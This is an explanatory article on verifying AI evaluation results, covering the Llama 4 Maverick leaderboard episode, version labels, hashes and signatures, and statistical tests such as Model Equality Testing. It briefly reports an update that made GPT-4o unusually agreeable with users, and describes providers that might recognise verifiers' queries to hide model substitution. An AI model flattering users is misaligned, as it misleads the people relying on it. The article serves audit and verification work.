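# Verification methods for AI systems: checking which model was evaluated and whether the result can be reproduced

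## Which model was tested, which is in use, and can the test be repeated

To evaluate an AI model, someone gives it a set of questions or tasks, grades the answers and reports a score. Companies publish scores when they release a model, and customers and regulators use them to judge what it can do and whether it is safe. An outsider (an auditor, regulator, researcher or customer, here called the verifier) uses verification methods to check which system a published result describes and whether the result can be reproduced. These methods range from reading public documents and questioning the model to cryptographic proofs and special hardware.

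Verification methods are needed largely because most users reach large models over the internet, sending text to a company's servers and getting text back under a product name. The company that trained the model, the developer, usually publishes the scores. The company that runs it, the provider, may be a different one. In either case, outsiders see only the product name and the answers.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

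On 5 April 2025 Meta released two language models for anyone to download, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. LMArena (earlier Chatbot Arena, now Arena) is a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating similar to a chess rating, where a higher number means more wins. This rating put Maverick in second place, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just under Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

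The version of Llama 4 Maverick that earned the LMArena rating was different from the one Meta released. The Verge reported that Meta's own materials described the LMArena entry as "optimized for conversationality". Many users noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on LMArena than at other hosts, even with the instructions Meta recommended, according to Interconnects' newsletter post *Llama 4*. LMArena then said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his weblog on 8 April, that Meta should have made clearer that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was a model customized to optimize for human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and promised to add the downloadable version. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which cautions that the score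 differences between models are often marginal.

Meta defended itself by saying that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants, and The Verge found no explicit LMArena rule against what Meta had done. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

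Someone who reads the number 1417 might want to know three separate things:

- Was the score computed as claimed, from the stated model's answers under the stated grading rules?
- Can somebody else repeat the test and get the same result? This property is reproducibility.
- Does the score describe the system that people use? This property is version fidelity.

In the Maverick case, the score seems to have been computed correctly. Voters did prefer the experimental variant's answers, and LMArena released data showing this. But outsiders could not repeat the test, because Meta had not released the variant. Simon Willison, an independent researcher, complained to The Verge that he could not even use the model with the high score. The version Meta did release ranked some thirty places lower, so the high score did not apply to the model in use.

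Changes in grading rules can also change the same model's score. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, at first did not credit multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". The Decoder reported that when the firm began to accept them, Scout's score on its index rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50. A verifier who got 43 for Scout and compared it with the earlier 36 could easily have suspected that a different model had been tested.

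LMArena's wider practice drew scrutiny the same month. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site before the Llama 4 release, and pointed out that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one available to customers. Arena's tightened policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that lists a model before its public release to confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. Arena delists the model if they turn out to differ, but the policy sets out no procedure for checking this, so in practice it relies on the developer's word and on what users happen to notice.

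### From a prompt to an answer

To see what "the same model" could mean, it helps to follow one question through a hosted service.

The provider's software usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see, before the user's text. It may also add documents from a search. A filter, often a smaller model, may block the request at this point. Otherwise, the software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the main model. The model is a list of numbers, called weights, that were set during training. Maverick has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them to process any one token.

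One pass through the weights yields a raw score *z* for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature, which the provider or the user sets. The logarithm of *p*ᵢ is the token's log-probability. A token with probability 0.9 has a log-probability of about −0.1, and one with probability 0.01 has a log-probability of about −4.6. In sampling, the software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the most probable token each time. A second filter may inspect the finished text before the user sees it.

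Providers have a financial reason to quantize a model's weights, which means rounding them to lower precision. Scout's 109 billion weights fill about 218 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 55 at 4 bits, which is why Meta could advertise that the quantized model fits on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Rounding shifts the raw scores a little. The top token usually stays the same, but when two tokens nearly tie, their order can flip, and the model then continues from a different text. Serving software and hardware can cause smaller shifts because they also affect rounding.

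The served configuration is everything on the path from request to answer that affects the answer, and a provider can change any of it without changing the product name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes how providers update the parts of this configuration on separate schedules and may serve different configurations to different regions, accounts or test groups at the same time. The most familiar change is an update to the weights. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then withdrew it within four days. The model was called "GPT-4o" throughout, so users could not tell which version they had, and researchers could not tell whether the previous week's findings still applied. A silent update is a change of this kind that the provider does not disclose but that users can see in the model's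 behaviour. Model substitution is serving a different or altered model under the promised name.

Changing the temperature can change a model's score even when the weights stay the same. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a true/false test in which the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across the questions. At a temperature of one, the expected score is the average of those probabilities, 67%. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, which is correct when its probability of answering correctly exceeds one half. This is true of three quarters of the questions, so the score rises to 75%.

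Developers often give a fixed set of weights, or snapshot, its own dated identifier. Using a snapshot keeps the weights the same, but the system prompt, filters, precision, sampling settings and software can still change. The Maverick launch had problems with both the weights and the setup around them. Two sets of weights shared one name, and quality varied among the companies hosting the downloadable version. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed the uneven quality to implementations that still needed stabilizing.

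### How close a repetition has to come

People use "reproduce" in different senses. The strictest standard is bitwise reproducibility, where the second run produces exactly the same output. That generally requires the same weights, software, kind of hardware and random numbers. A statistical standard requires only that the two scores differ by no more than chance would explain. Most readers of a leaderboard care about a still looser standard, which is whether the conclusion holds, for example that model A beats model B or that the model stays below some danger threshold.

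A result can be reproducible by one standard and not by another. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to Chatbot Arena under two names and cited the different scores as a sign of unreliability. Arena replied that the scores, 1069 and 1054, had margins of roughly 20 to 27 points either way, so the intervals overlapped. On those numbers the result did reproduce statistically, but a ranking that depended on a 15-point gap would not have. The opposite happened when Llama 4 was rescored. Scout's index moved by seven points, but Maverick stayed ahead of Scout.

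How much can chance explain? Suppose a model answers 60% of 500 questions correctly. For right-or-wrong grading, Miller gives the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, as

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. Two independent runs each carry this error, so the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × 2.2, about 3.1 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the range that covers 95% of cases. Two honest runs of an unchanged model can therefore differ by about 6 points, say 57% and 63%, without anything being wrong.

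That figure is an upper limit if both runs use the same 500 questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise from a model varying its answers to the same question from the noise from the choice of questions. When the questions are fixed, only the first kind remains, and its share of the variance depends on the test. In an example from Miller where question difficulty is spread evenly, that share is two thirds, which would reduce the 6 points to about 5. If the test is repeated with new questions that come in groups, the error can instead be larger than the simple formula gives. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Published comparisons often ignore these effects, and according to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such statistics, two runs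 of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

Repeating a benchmark is therefore a weak test of whether a provider is running the model that was evaluated. Suppose a verifier flags any provider whose two runs differ by more than 6 points, and this threshold wrongly flags 5% of honest providers (the false-alarm rate). If a provider switches to a cheaper version whose true score is 2 points lower, the verifier has only about a one-in-ten chance of detecting the change (the test's power). Raising that chance to four in five at the same false-alarm rate would require roughly 9,400 questions per run.

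Adding more questions would not make total scores any better at distinguishing two models that are equally accurate. Two unrelated models can each get 300 of the 500 questions right and so have the same total. If their successes were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on only about 52% of the questions (0.6² + 0.4²). Comparing totals discards most of the information that could tell the models apart, while comparing results question by question, or comparing log-probabilities, keeps much more of it.

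### Hashes and commitments

A verifier with access to the model file can identify the model much more precisely by using a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct two different files with the same hash. If a developer publishes the hash of the weights it evaluated, anyone who downloads weights can compute their hash and compare the two. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that ordinary software security relies on this practice, and that an audit of a device's built-in software refers to the hash of the exact file the auditors examined.

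A published hash can also serve as a commitment, which lets a party fix something now and reveal it later. A developer can publish the hash of a model, a test set or a log of answers on the day of the evaluation and keep the contents secret. If it later shows the contents to an auditor, the auditor can recompute the hash to check whether anything has changed. A plain hash is not enough to keep short or predictable contents secret. If the content is the answer to a multiple-choice question, an outsider can hash A, B, C and D and see which matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random string before hashing and disclose it when the contents are revealed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) describes a related proposal called "hashmarks", in which benchmark makers publish hashes of the correct answers so that others can run the test in the open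 without the answers leaking into training data.

A hash of a hosted model's weights depends only on the contents of the weights file. Saving the same model in another file format changes the hash, but changing the system prompt does not. More seriously, users of a hosted service receive answers but never the file, so the provider can publish a correct hash of the evaluated weights and run different weights on its servers. The hash records which weights the provider said it would run, but showing that those weights produced a given answer requires further evidence.

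### Drift and concealment

How strong that evidence must be depends on what the verifier is worried about. Ristea and Mavroudis distinguish two situations, and nearly every method for checking a hosted model works better in one than in the other.

In the milder case, the provider is honest but the system changes over time, as engineers patch the serving software, tighten a filter or move traffic to new chips. The model's name then no longer refers to the same system that evaluators tested. A researcher who fails to replicate a published finding cannot tell whether the finding was wrong, the methods differed or the model changed. A check for this kind of drift only needs to be sensitive enough to detect it, since nobody is trying to defeat the check.

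In the harder case, the provider has a reason to hide a change. It may want to save money with a smaller or more heavily quantized model, or to keep a safety certificate that the new version would not earn. Such a provider may recognize the verifier's questions and make those answers look right. A test that is sensitive to changes is therefore not enough, and the verifier also needs questions that blend in with ordinary traffic or evidence that the provider cannot fabricate. Results obtained with an unsuspecting provider are weak evidence of how well a method would work in this case.

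Maverick fits neither description neatly. Meta disclosed the experimental version in its announcement, but readers missed the disclosure or did not understand it. A verifier might well meet more cases like this than outright fraud, which is some reason to take simple checks of public documents seriously.

### Other senses of "verification", and where the research began

In computer science "verification" often means formal verification: a mathematical proof that a program or network can or cannot respond in certain ways to certain inputs. Researchers have applied it to small neural networks that help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. In 2024 Reuel and colleagues judged it largely untested for advanced AI models, with many methods becoming too complex at that scale. Verifying an evaluation result asks for less. A verifier can establish that a given model scored 60% on a given test without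 proving anything about how it would answer other questions. (Some of the methods do use mathematical proofs, but what they prove is that a particular computation took place.)

Validation, or checking that a test measures what it should, is also a separate matter. In the comparisons LMArena published, the experimental Maverick wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The Decoder reported that the entry fell from second place to fifth when the site adjusted for style. Singh and colleagues argue that developers can overfit to the leaderboard more generally. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test set, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items with an AI judge and no human votes, so the gain is weak evidence about the live site.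 Proof that the ranked and released models were identical would not settle this dispute.

The looser sense of the word comes from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report that dozens of researchers at companies, universities and policy institutes wrote after a workshop in April 2019. They observed that AI companies were adopting ethics principles that outsiders could not check, and proposed that developers make verifiable claims. By this they meant falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely, even if not certain. They recommended ten mechanisms covering institutions, software and hardware. Several are precursors of the methods now in use: third-party audits, audit trails that record how a system was built and run, and secure hardware for machine learning.

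Four years later, Reuel and colleagues turned the programme into a catalogue of unsolved technical problems. In their terms, finding out what data a model learned from is assessment, while confirming or refuting the claim that it learned from a particular dataset is verification. One of their open questions is how to verify that the deployed model version is the one that was audited. They outline a possible solution in which the auditor tests the whole system inside protected hardware, the hardware issues a certificate of what it ran, and users later request a matching certificate with each answer. The main obstacles they saw were the large amount of computation needed to run everything in protected hardware and the possibility that providers might change their systems more often than anyone can audit them. In that case, users would mostly learn from an accurate certificate that nobody had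 yet evaluated the version they were using.

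## What documents, version labels and file signatures show

Without a provider's cooperation or access to its machines, a verifier can read the safety report published with a model (usually called a system card or model card) and the provider's list of model names, changelog, retirement schedule and terms of service. The verifier can also record the labels returned with each answer from the API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to the model. If the documents and labels are consistent, they might be enough to trace a published score to the model answering requests today.

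### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) tried to trace this link at nine developers that run their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and at seven hosts that run other companies' models, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Together AI. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about version names, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, retirement of old models, traceability of safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. Four more questions apply only to hosts. One person scored all the providers from public documents and ordinary API access, recording a source, a date and a quotation for each score. A co-author then audited the evidence, which had more than 270 entries, but did not score the providers again, so nobody knows how closely a second rater would have agreed.

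The totals ran from 8 points out of 37 for Meta, whose API was partly closed to outsiders during the study, to 23 for OpenAI. The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals:

| What outsiders can find | Developers |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names in the API | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Safety evaluations with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to pin one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
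| Terms of service that permit benchmarking | 3 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each general name points to | 2 of 9 |
| An evaluation that names the pinned snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to match an API response to an evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, but they do not say which callable version the results belong to. In its GPT-5 system card, for example, OpenAI gives safety scores by category for several variants and refers to the tested systems as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Its API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card does not show how the two sets of names correspond. An auditor who wanted to repeat the safety tests would not know which snapshot to call.

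Anthropic came closest. It states in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can call by a fixed name. Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit because it reported some dangerous-capability results as the highest score across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards.

The score of zero for matching a response to an evaluation depends on how strictly one reads the question. The scorecard's appendix requires only that an outsider can map the API model to a published evaluation from public information, and Opus 4.7 arguably passes. But in their analysis, Abraham and Bucknall require a way to confirm that the served weights, system prompt and filters match the evaluated ones. Documents can hardly meet that standard for any hosted model, since the provider writes both the document and the label.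 The zero therefore reflects the limits of this kind of evidence more than a failing by the nine companies.

Running a model on a different host adds further uncertainty. Microsoft's Azure service by default applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI states that it serves the open model gpt-oss-120b at 4-bit precision, while Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to publish this setting, which suggests that the others could too.

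### Contracts and proposed triggers

An outsider who tests the model to fill the gap may be restricted by the developer's terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, but only Cohere's terms mention it explicitly. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, they relied on broader clauses about competing products, which a company might or might not apply to an auditor. In July 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause. Benchmarking was among the concerns listed in press reports that Abraham and Bucknall cite. That case involved a direct rival, so it is weak evidence of how a company would treat a university researcher. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking.

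They also propose replacing vague legal terms such as "material change" with three triggers:

- A capability trigger applies when an update shifts benchmark results or refusals past a threshold, or adds a dangerous capability. The provider must then evaluate the model again in full.
- A drift trigger applies when answers to a large fixed set of prompts move past a threshold. The provider must then update its documentation.
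- A component trigger applies when the provider changes a system prompt, filter, search component, routing rule or similar part. The provider must then log the change within a set time.

The thresholds are only illustrative, and Abraham and Bucknall accept that providers could tune their models to a known set of prompts. The component trigger would cover changes that current rules mostly miss, because those rules apply mainly to the model itself. It would also be the hardest for outsiders to enforce, since only the provider can see that a filter or routing rule has changed.

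### Names that move and names that stay fixed

An alias is a model name that the provider can point to a newer version. Between May 2024 and December 2025, DeepSeek served ten successive versions under the name deepseek-chat, according to its *Change Log*. An upgrade in March 2025 raised the model's reported score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4. A score for "deepseek-chat" published without a date is therefore nearly useless for comparison.

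DeepSeek announced each of these upgrades, so a reader who knows when a test took place can look up the version. The company scheduled the name's retirement for 24 July 2026 but still moves existing names to new versions. In October 2026 it did this with deepseek-flash, five weeks after launch, and the reported score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 31.2 to 42.3.

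Anthropic's recent model names, such as claude-opus-4-7, carry no date, but its *Model IDs and versioning* describes each as one fixed snapshot whose weights never change. The slightly older claude-sonnet-4-5 has the same format but is an alias. Anthropic says this is commonly misunderstood, and some recent papers do get it wrong. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) treats claude-opus-4-7 as a model that could change without notice because its name has no date, and *MC-CXR* (2026), a benchmark of models that read chest X-rays, lists it as an alias. Even Abraham and Bucknall use claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias in one passage and describe that generation's names as fixed in another. These mistakes make researchers more cautious than they need to be. Mistaking an alias for a snapshot would do more harm, because a researcher would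 then trust a comparison between two different models.

Anthropic's promise is also limited, because the company says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a fixed model can change, and that these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

### Referential stability

Ristea and Mavroudis offer a notation for saying when a name is good enough. They write *r*(*i*; *c*) for the configuration that an identifier *i* reaches in circumstances *c*, such as a particular date, region or account. The set *C* contains all the circumstances in which people want to rely on a result. The identifier has referential stability over *C*, written stable(*r*, *i*, *C*), if

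*r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in *C*,

where *s* is one and the same configuration. If the identifier leads nowhere, for instance because the provider has retired the name, its value is ⊥. A claim about a model is "bound" when stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) holds and the value is not ⊥. Otherwise it is "unbound": it may have been true of the system that someone tested, but later readers cannot get back to that system from the name.

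If *i* is deepseek-chat and *C* is October and November 2025, the name was stable with respect to model version, because DeepSeek lists no upgrade in those months. If *C* is extended to 1 December, the name also refers to DeepSeek-V3.2, and the October results become unbound even if the testers made no mistakes. The mapping *r* also matters, because looking up the name and date together in the changelog can identify a version when the name alone cannot. That lookup still misses any filter or serving change that the changelog omits.

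### OpenAI's fingerprint field

The most detailed label that Ristea and Mavroudis found was system_fingerprint, a short code that OpenAI returns with answers from one of its APIs. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) defined it as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. The code would change when a user altered the request or when OpenAI updated its infrastructure, which might happen "a few times a year".

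Ristea and Mavroudis tested this between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent the same prompt from one account in batches of 100 requests, with the temperature set to zero and a fixed seed (the number that sets the random draws). They collected 69,600 codes, 11,600 for each of six model names.

| Model name requested (steadiest first) | Share of the most common code | Distinct codes |
|---|---|---|
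| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

If a researcher compares two requests picked at random from those two months, the chance that their codes match is the sum of the squared shares, which cannot exceed the largest share. Even for the steadiest name, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, the codes would therefore differ at least 81% of the time, too often for the field to be a useful alarm for model changes.

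A new code shows, if the provider reports it honestly, that something in the serving setup differed. The difference could equally be in the weights, the software release or the type of chip, so the codes do not establish that OpenAI kept changing its models. Patterns in the data favour changes in software or hardware. The names gpt-4o and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 shared 121 codes, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the first pointed to the second. The May and November 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o shared no codes with any other name, as expected if each snapshot ran on its own large and changing collection of server setups while its weights stayed the same.

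Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that dated names do not refer to a consistent configuration. But they define a name as unstable only if its configurations differ materially, and the codes don't show whether they do. The data do support their narrower conclusion that nobody can use the field to recover the system an evaluator tested.

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) compared the labels returned by providers with the answers themselves. They repeatedly sent identical requests asking a model to rank ten candidates. At four providers, median agreement between repeated answers ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. None of these labels, including system_fingerprint, predicted how stable the answers would be. In an earlier test, 22 of 100 identical requests produced a different result the next day, although every recorded label was the same.

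Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their task was a worst case because the candidates were nearly tied, so ordinary questions should give steadier answers. But an unchanged code does not guarantee an unchanged answer. In OpenAI's own 2023 demonstration, five requests with the same seed, a temperature of zero and the same code produced four different texts. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide tells developers only that they "may see different outputs" when the code changes. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API lacks it.

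### Hashed versions and signed files

A label is more useful if it depends on the contents of what it names. Replicate, one of the seven hosts in the scorecard, identifies each deployed version by a content hash and keeps old versions available. According to Replicate's *Model versions*, a model gets a new version whenever its author retrains it, fixes a bug in the code or updates a dependency, so the label also covers some of the software around the weights. Abraham and Bucknall call this the strongest link they found.

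They overstate what the hash proves when they write that an evaluator who records it can later verify that the served model is bit-identical to the one tested, because the customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash names. The scheme also has a large exception, since Replicate's *Official models* describes more than 100 models that customers call without specifying a version and that the company keeps up to date.

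For downloadable models, a digital signature adds the publisher's identity to the hash. The publisher lists the hash of every file in a manifest and signs the list with a private key. Anyone can then use the publisher's public certificate to check that the holder of that key signed these exact files. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The signature covers the weights, configuration and tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens), so a verifier would notice if someone had swapped any of them.

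Many users, however, run a different file from the one the developer released. To fit a model on their own computers they download a quantized copy, often made by a third party. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, describe the copy *Q* as the output of a conversion *T*:

*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*)

Here *W* is the original weights, *θ* the recipe that sets the precision of each part, *C* the calibration data that guides the rounding, *M* the non-weight parts such as the tokenizer, and *E* the software and hardware that did the conversion. The developer's signature on *W* does not cover the converted model *Q*. The converter could sign *Q*, but this would only show who made it, since a dishonest converter could also sign an altered copy. To confirm that *Q* came from *W*, a verifier has to repeat the conversion and compare hashes.

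Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that use GGUF, a common format for quantized models. None of the 198 that qualified recorded all the inputs needed to reproduce the conversion, partly because GGUF has no field for the conversion environment. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them.

Liu and Tsai also tried to reproduce eight quantized files from four repositories using the published information, and only one came out identical. They then supplied two missing details: the precision recipe, and whether the compiler had fused multiplication and addition into one step. Fusing means rounding once instead of twice, which occasionally changes how a near-tie is rounded and therefore which weights are stored. With both details, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on one type of processor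 and five on another. Publishers could therefore make most such files reproducible by recording a few settings, at least for recent software, though all eight files came from a single publisher. They would also have to supply the calibration data, since Liu and Tsai could not recreate it exactly from the same source text.

Without exact matching, tampering can be mistaken for legitimate variation. Liu and Tsai estimated that in one small model, about two million scattered edits, just under 0.2% of the weights they examined, could pass for differences between computers. Their statistical checks also failed to detect a targeted change that altered the model's answer. They propose that converters sign a manifest of all the inputs and that independent parties repeat the conversion and post the results in a public log. These measures would not expose a model whose original weights were malicious.

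With a hosted model, a signature has the same limit as a published hash, because the verifier never receives the file. Showing that the provider loaded the signed version would require something like a hardware attestation.

### Whether behaviour changed

If no record links an evaluation score to a service, that is not evidence that the service has changed. A provider could serve exactly the same system for a year without a changelog. Similarly, Abraham and Bucknall do not treat low scores on their scorecard as signs of misconduct.

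*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, combines a review of documents with tests of behaviour. The review covered seven developers and six hosts. As in the other review, none of the 13 publicly documented a full chain from evaluation to service. The study's standard also included a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to a new evaluation. Since both reviews probably drew on many of the same companies' pages, their agreement supports the scoring but adds little new evidence about the industry.

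One of the four tests looked at safety responses that redirect the user without refusing. The others compared services offering DeepSeek V3, languages within one service, and answers to repeated prompts at deterministic settings over 30 days. Behaviour varied with the type of response, the service, the language and time. The researchers could not tell why, because no public record tied any of the services to a particular evaluated model.

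Variation over time is also hard to interpret without a baseline. When Zhu and Zhang repeated identical requests, agreement between the answers was 0.805 within one day and 0.800 across days. Nearly all of the disagreement was therefore present within a single day, but someone who saw only the across-day figure might have reported it as drift.

Better-designed comparisons can reveal more. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), researchers compared a hosted model's answers in June and August, using the same pinned checkpoint and request format. One component of the bias had halved while a related one had not moved, and the model had begun to refuse two questions about veterinary cases. They concluded that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior". They caught the shift because they had kept June's answers and measured the components separately; a single overall score could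 have hidden it.

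## Statistical tests on a model's answers

The same model words its answers differently from one run to the next, so a verifier learns little by comparing one answer from a service with one from the evaluated model. A statistical test on many answers from each can estimate whether both sets plausibly come from the same model. The verifier needs ordinary access to the service and a trusted source of answers from the evaluated model, called the reference.

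### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned this idea into a procedure that works on text alone. The verifier chooses 20 to 25 prompts and requests about ten answers to each from the service and about ten from the reference, with the same temperature and length limit. The verifier then tests the hypothesis that the two sources give every possible answer with the same probability.

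Counting how often each answer occurs would be hopeless. Llama 3 picks each token from a vocabulary of 128,256, so two samples of 50-token answers may not have a single complete answer in common. Gao and colleagues instead measure how similar the answers are, using a similarity score called a kernel. Their kernel is zero for answers to different prompts. For answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which both have the same token:

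*k*(*y*, *y*′) = Σᵢ 1[*y*ᵢ = *y*′ᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 if the tokens at position *i* match and 0 if they differ. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, then compares similarity within each source with similarity between the two:

MMD(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*w*, *w*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *w*)]

Here *y* and *y*′ are independent answers from the reference *P*, *w* and *w*′ are independent answers from the service *Q*, and E is the average. If *P* and *Q* are identical, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

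Suppose the reference answers a prompt with "the red car" and "the red bus", and the service answers with "the blue car" and "the blue van". The two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the two service answers. The four pairs with one answer from each source match in 2, 1, 1 and 1 positions, an average of 1.25. The estimated MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.25 = 1.5.

To judge whether 1.5 is large, the verifier repeatedly shuffles the labels "reference" and "service" among the answers and recalculates the MMD. If both sources are the same, the labels are arbitrary, so the true labelling should give a typical value. The p-value is the share of labellings with an MMD at least as large as that of the true labelling. In the example, there are only three ways to split four answers into two pairs, with MMDs of 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The true split gives the largest value, but the p-value is still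 one third. With 250 answers from each source, there are enough labellings for the p-value to fall far below 0.05 when the models differ.

The choice of kernel determines which differences the test can detect. A kernel that registers only exact duplicates would eventually detect any difference, but it needs far more answers than most verifiers can buy. A kernel that registers only whether answers are correct turns the test into a comparison of benchmark scores, with the weaknesses described earlier. A kernel that counts matching tokens can in principle miss some differences, but it needed the fewest samples of the five statistics that Gao and colleagues compared.

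In laboratory tests, five Mistral and Llama models continued short passages from Wikipedia in five languages. A statistical test compared their answers with those of altered versions, which had been quantized or given a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognize its own text later. With ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 32-bit from 16-bit weights, though few customers would object to that change.

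After Gao and colleagues lightly retrained Llama 3 8B, using 1,000 examples and 42 steps, the test also detected the change more than half the time, even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages. It was even better at detecting a different model. Among 13 models, its power was 100% for every pair except some within the Llama family. For Llama 3.1 8B against Llama 3.1 70B, it was 75%. A provider cutting costs might find that kind of swap most attractive, because the small model costs much less to run and gives similar answers.

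### The audit of 31 Llama endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (one model at one provider) for four Llama models that Meta had released for download. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights, so that providers could use either. They also lowered the false-alarm rate to 1% and repeated each test ten times, failing an endpoint if at least half the repetitions rejected it. The most expensive single test cost 93 cents.

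Eleven endpoints failed: all four at Perplexity, three of four at Amazon Bedrock, two of four at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. All the endpoints at Azure, Deepinfra, Together AI and Anyscale passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, but according to the paper, the company did not see the results before publication. Prompts asking for code or for help with a task exposed more differences than the Wikipedia passages did, so an auditor who used only the Wikipedia passages would have passed several of the failing endpoints.

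Some deviations were large. The MMD between Perplexity's Llama 3 8B and Meta's weights was 0.03, about the same as between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an unrelated model. The test cannot distinguish a different model from Meta's exact weights run at a lower temperature than the auditors had requested. A lower temperature could explain why Perplexity's sample answers were more alike than the reference's.

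A pass was also ambiguous. Together AI was one of only two providers that disclosed a change likely to affect answers, in its case quantization, yet its endpoints passed. Either the models in the audit were not quantized or the test failed to detect it. The audit is over two years old and covers models that few people would choose today, so it is now useful mainly as evidence that ordinary commercial hosting can detectably change a model's answers.

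### The rank-based uniformity test

Model Equality Testing requires a verifier to send the same prompt repeatedly, which is expensive and looks unlike ordinary use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses one answer per prompt from the service. The verifier generates the other answers by running the reference weights on their own computer.

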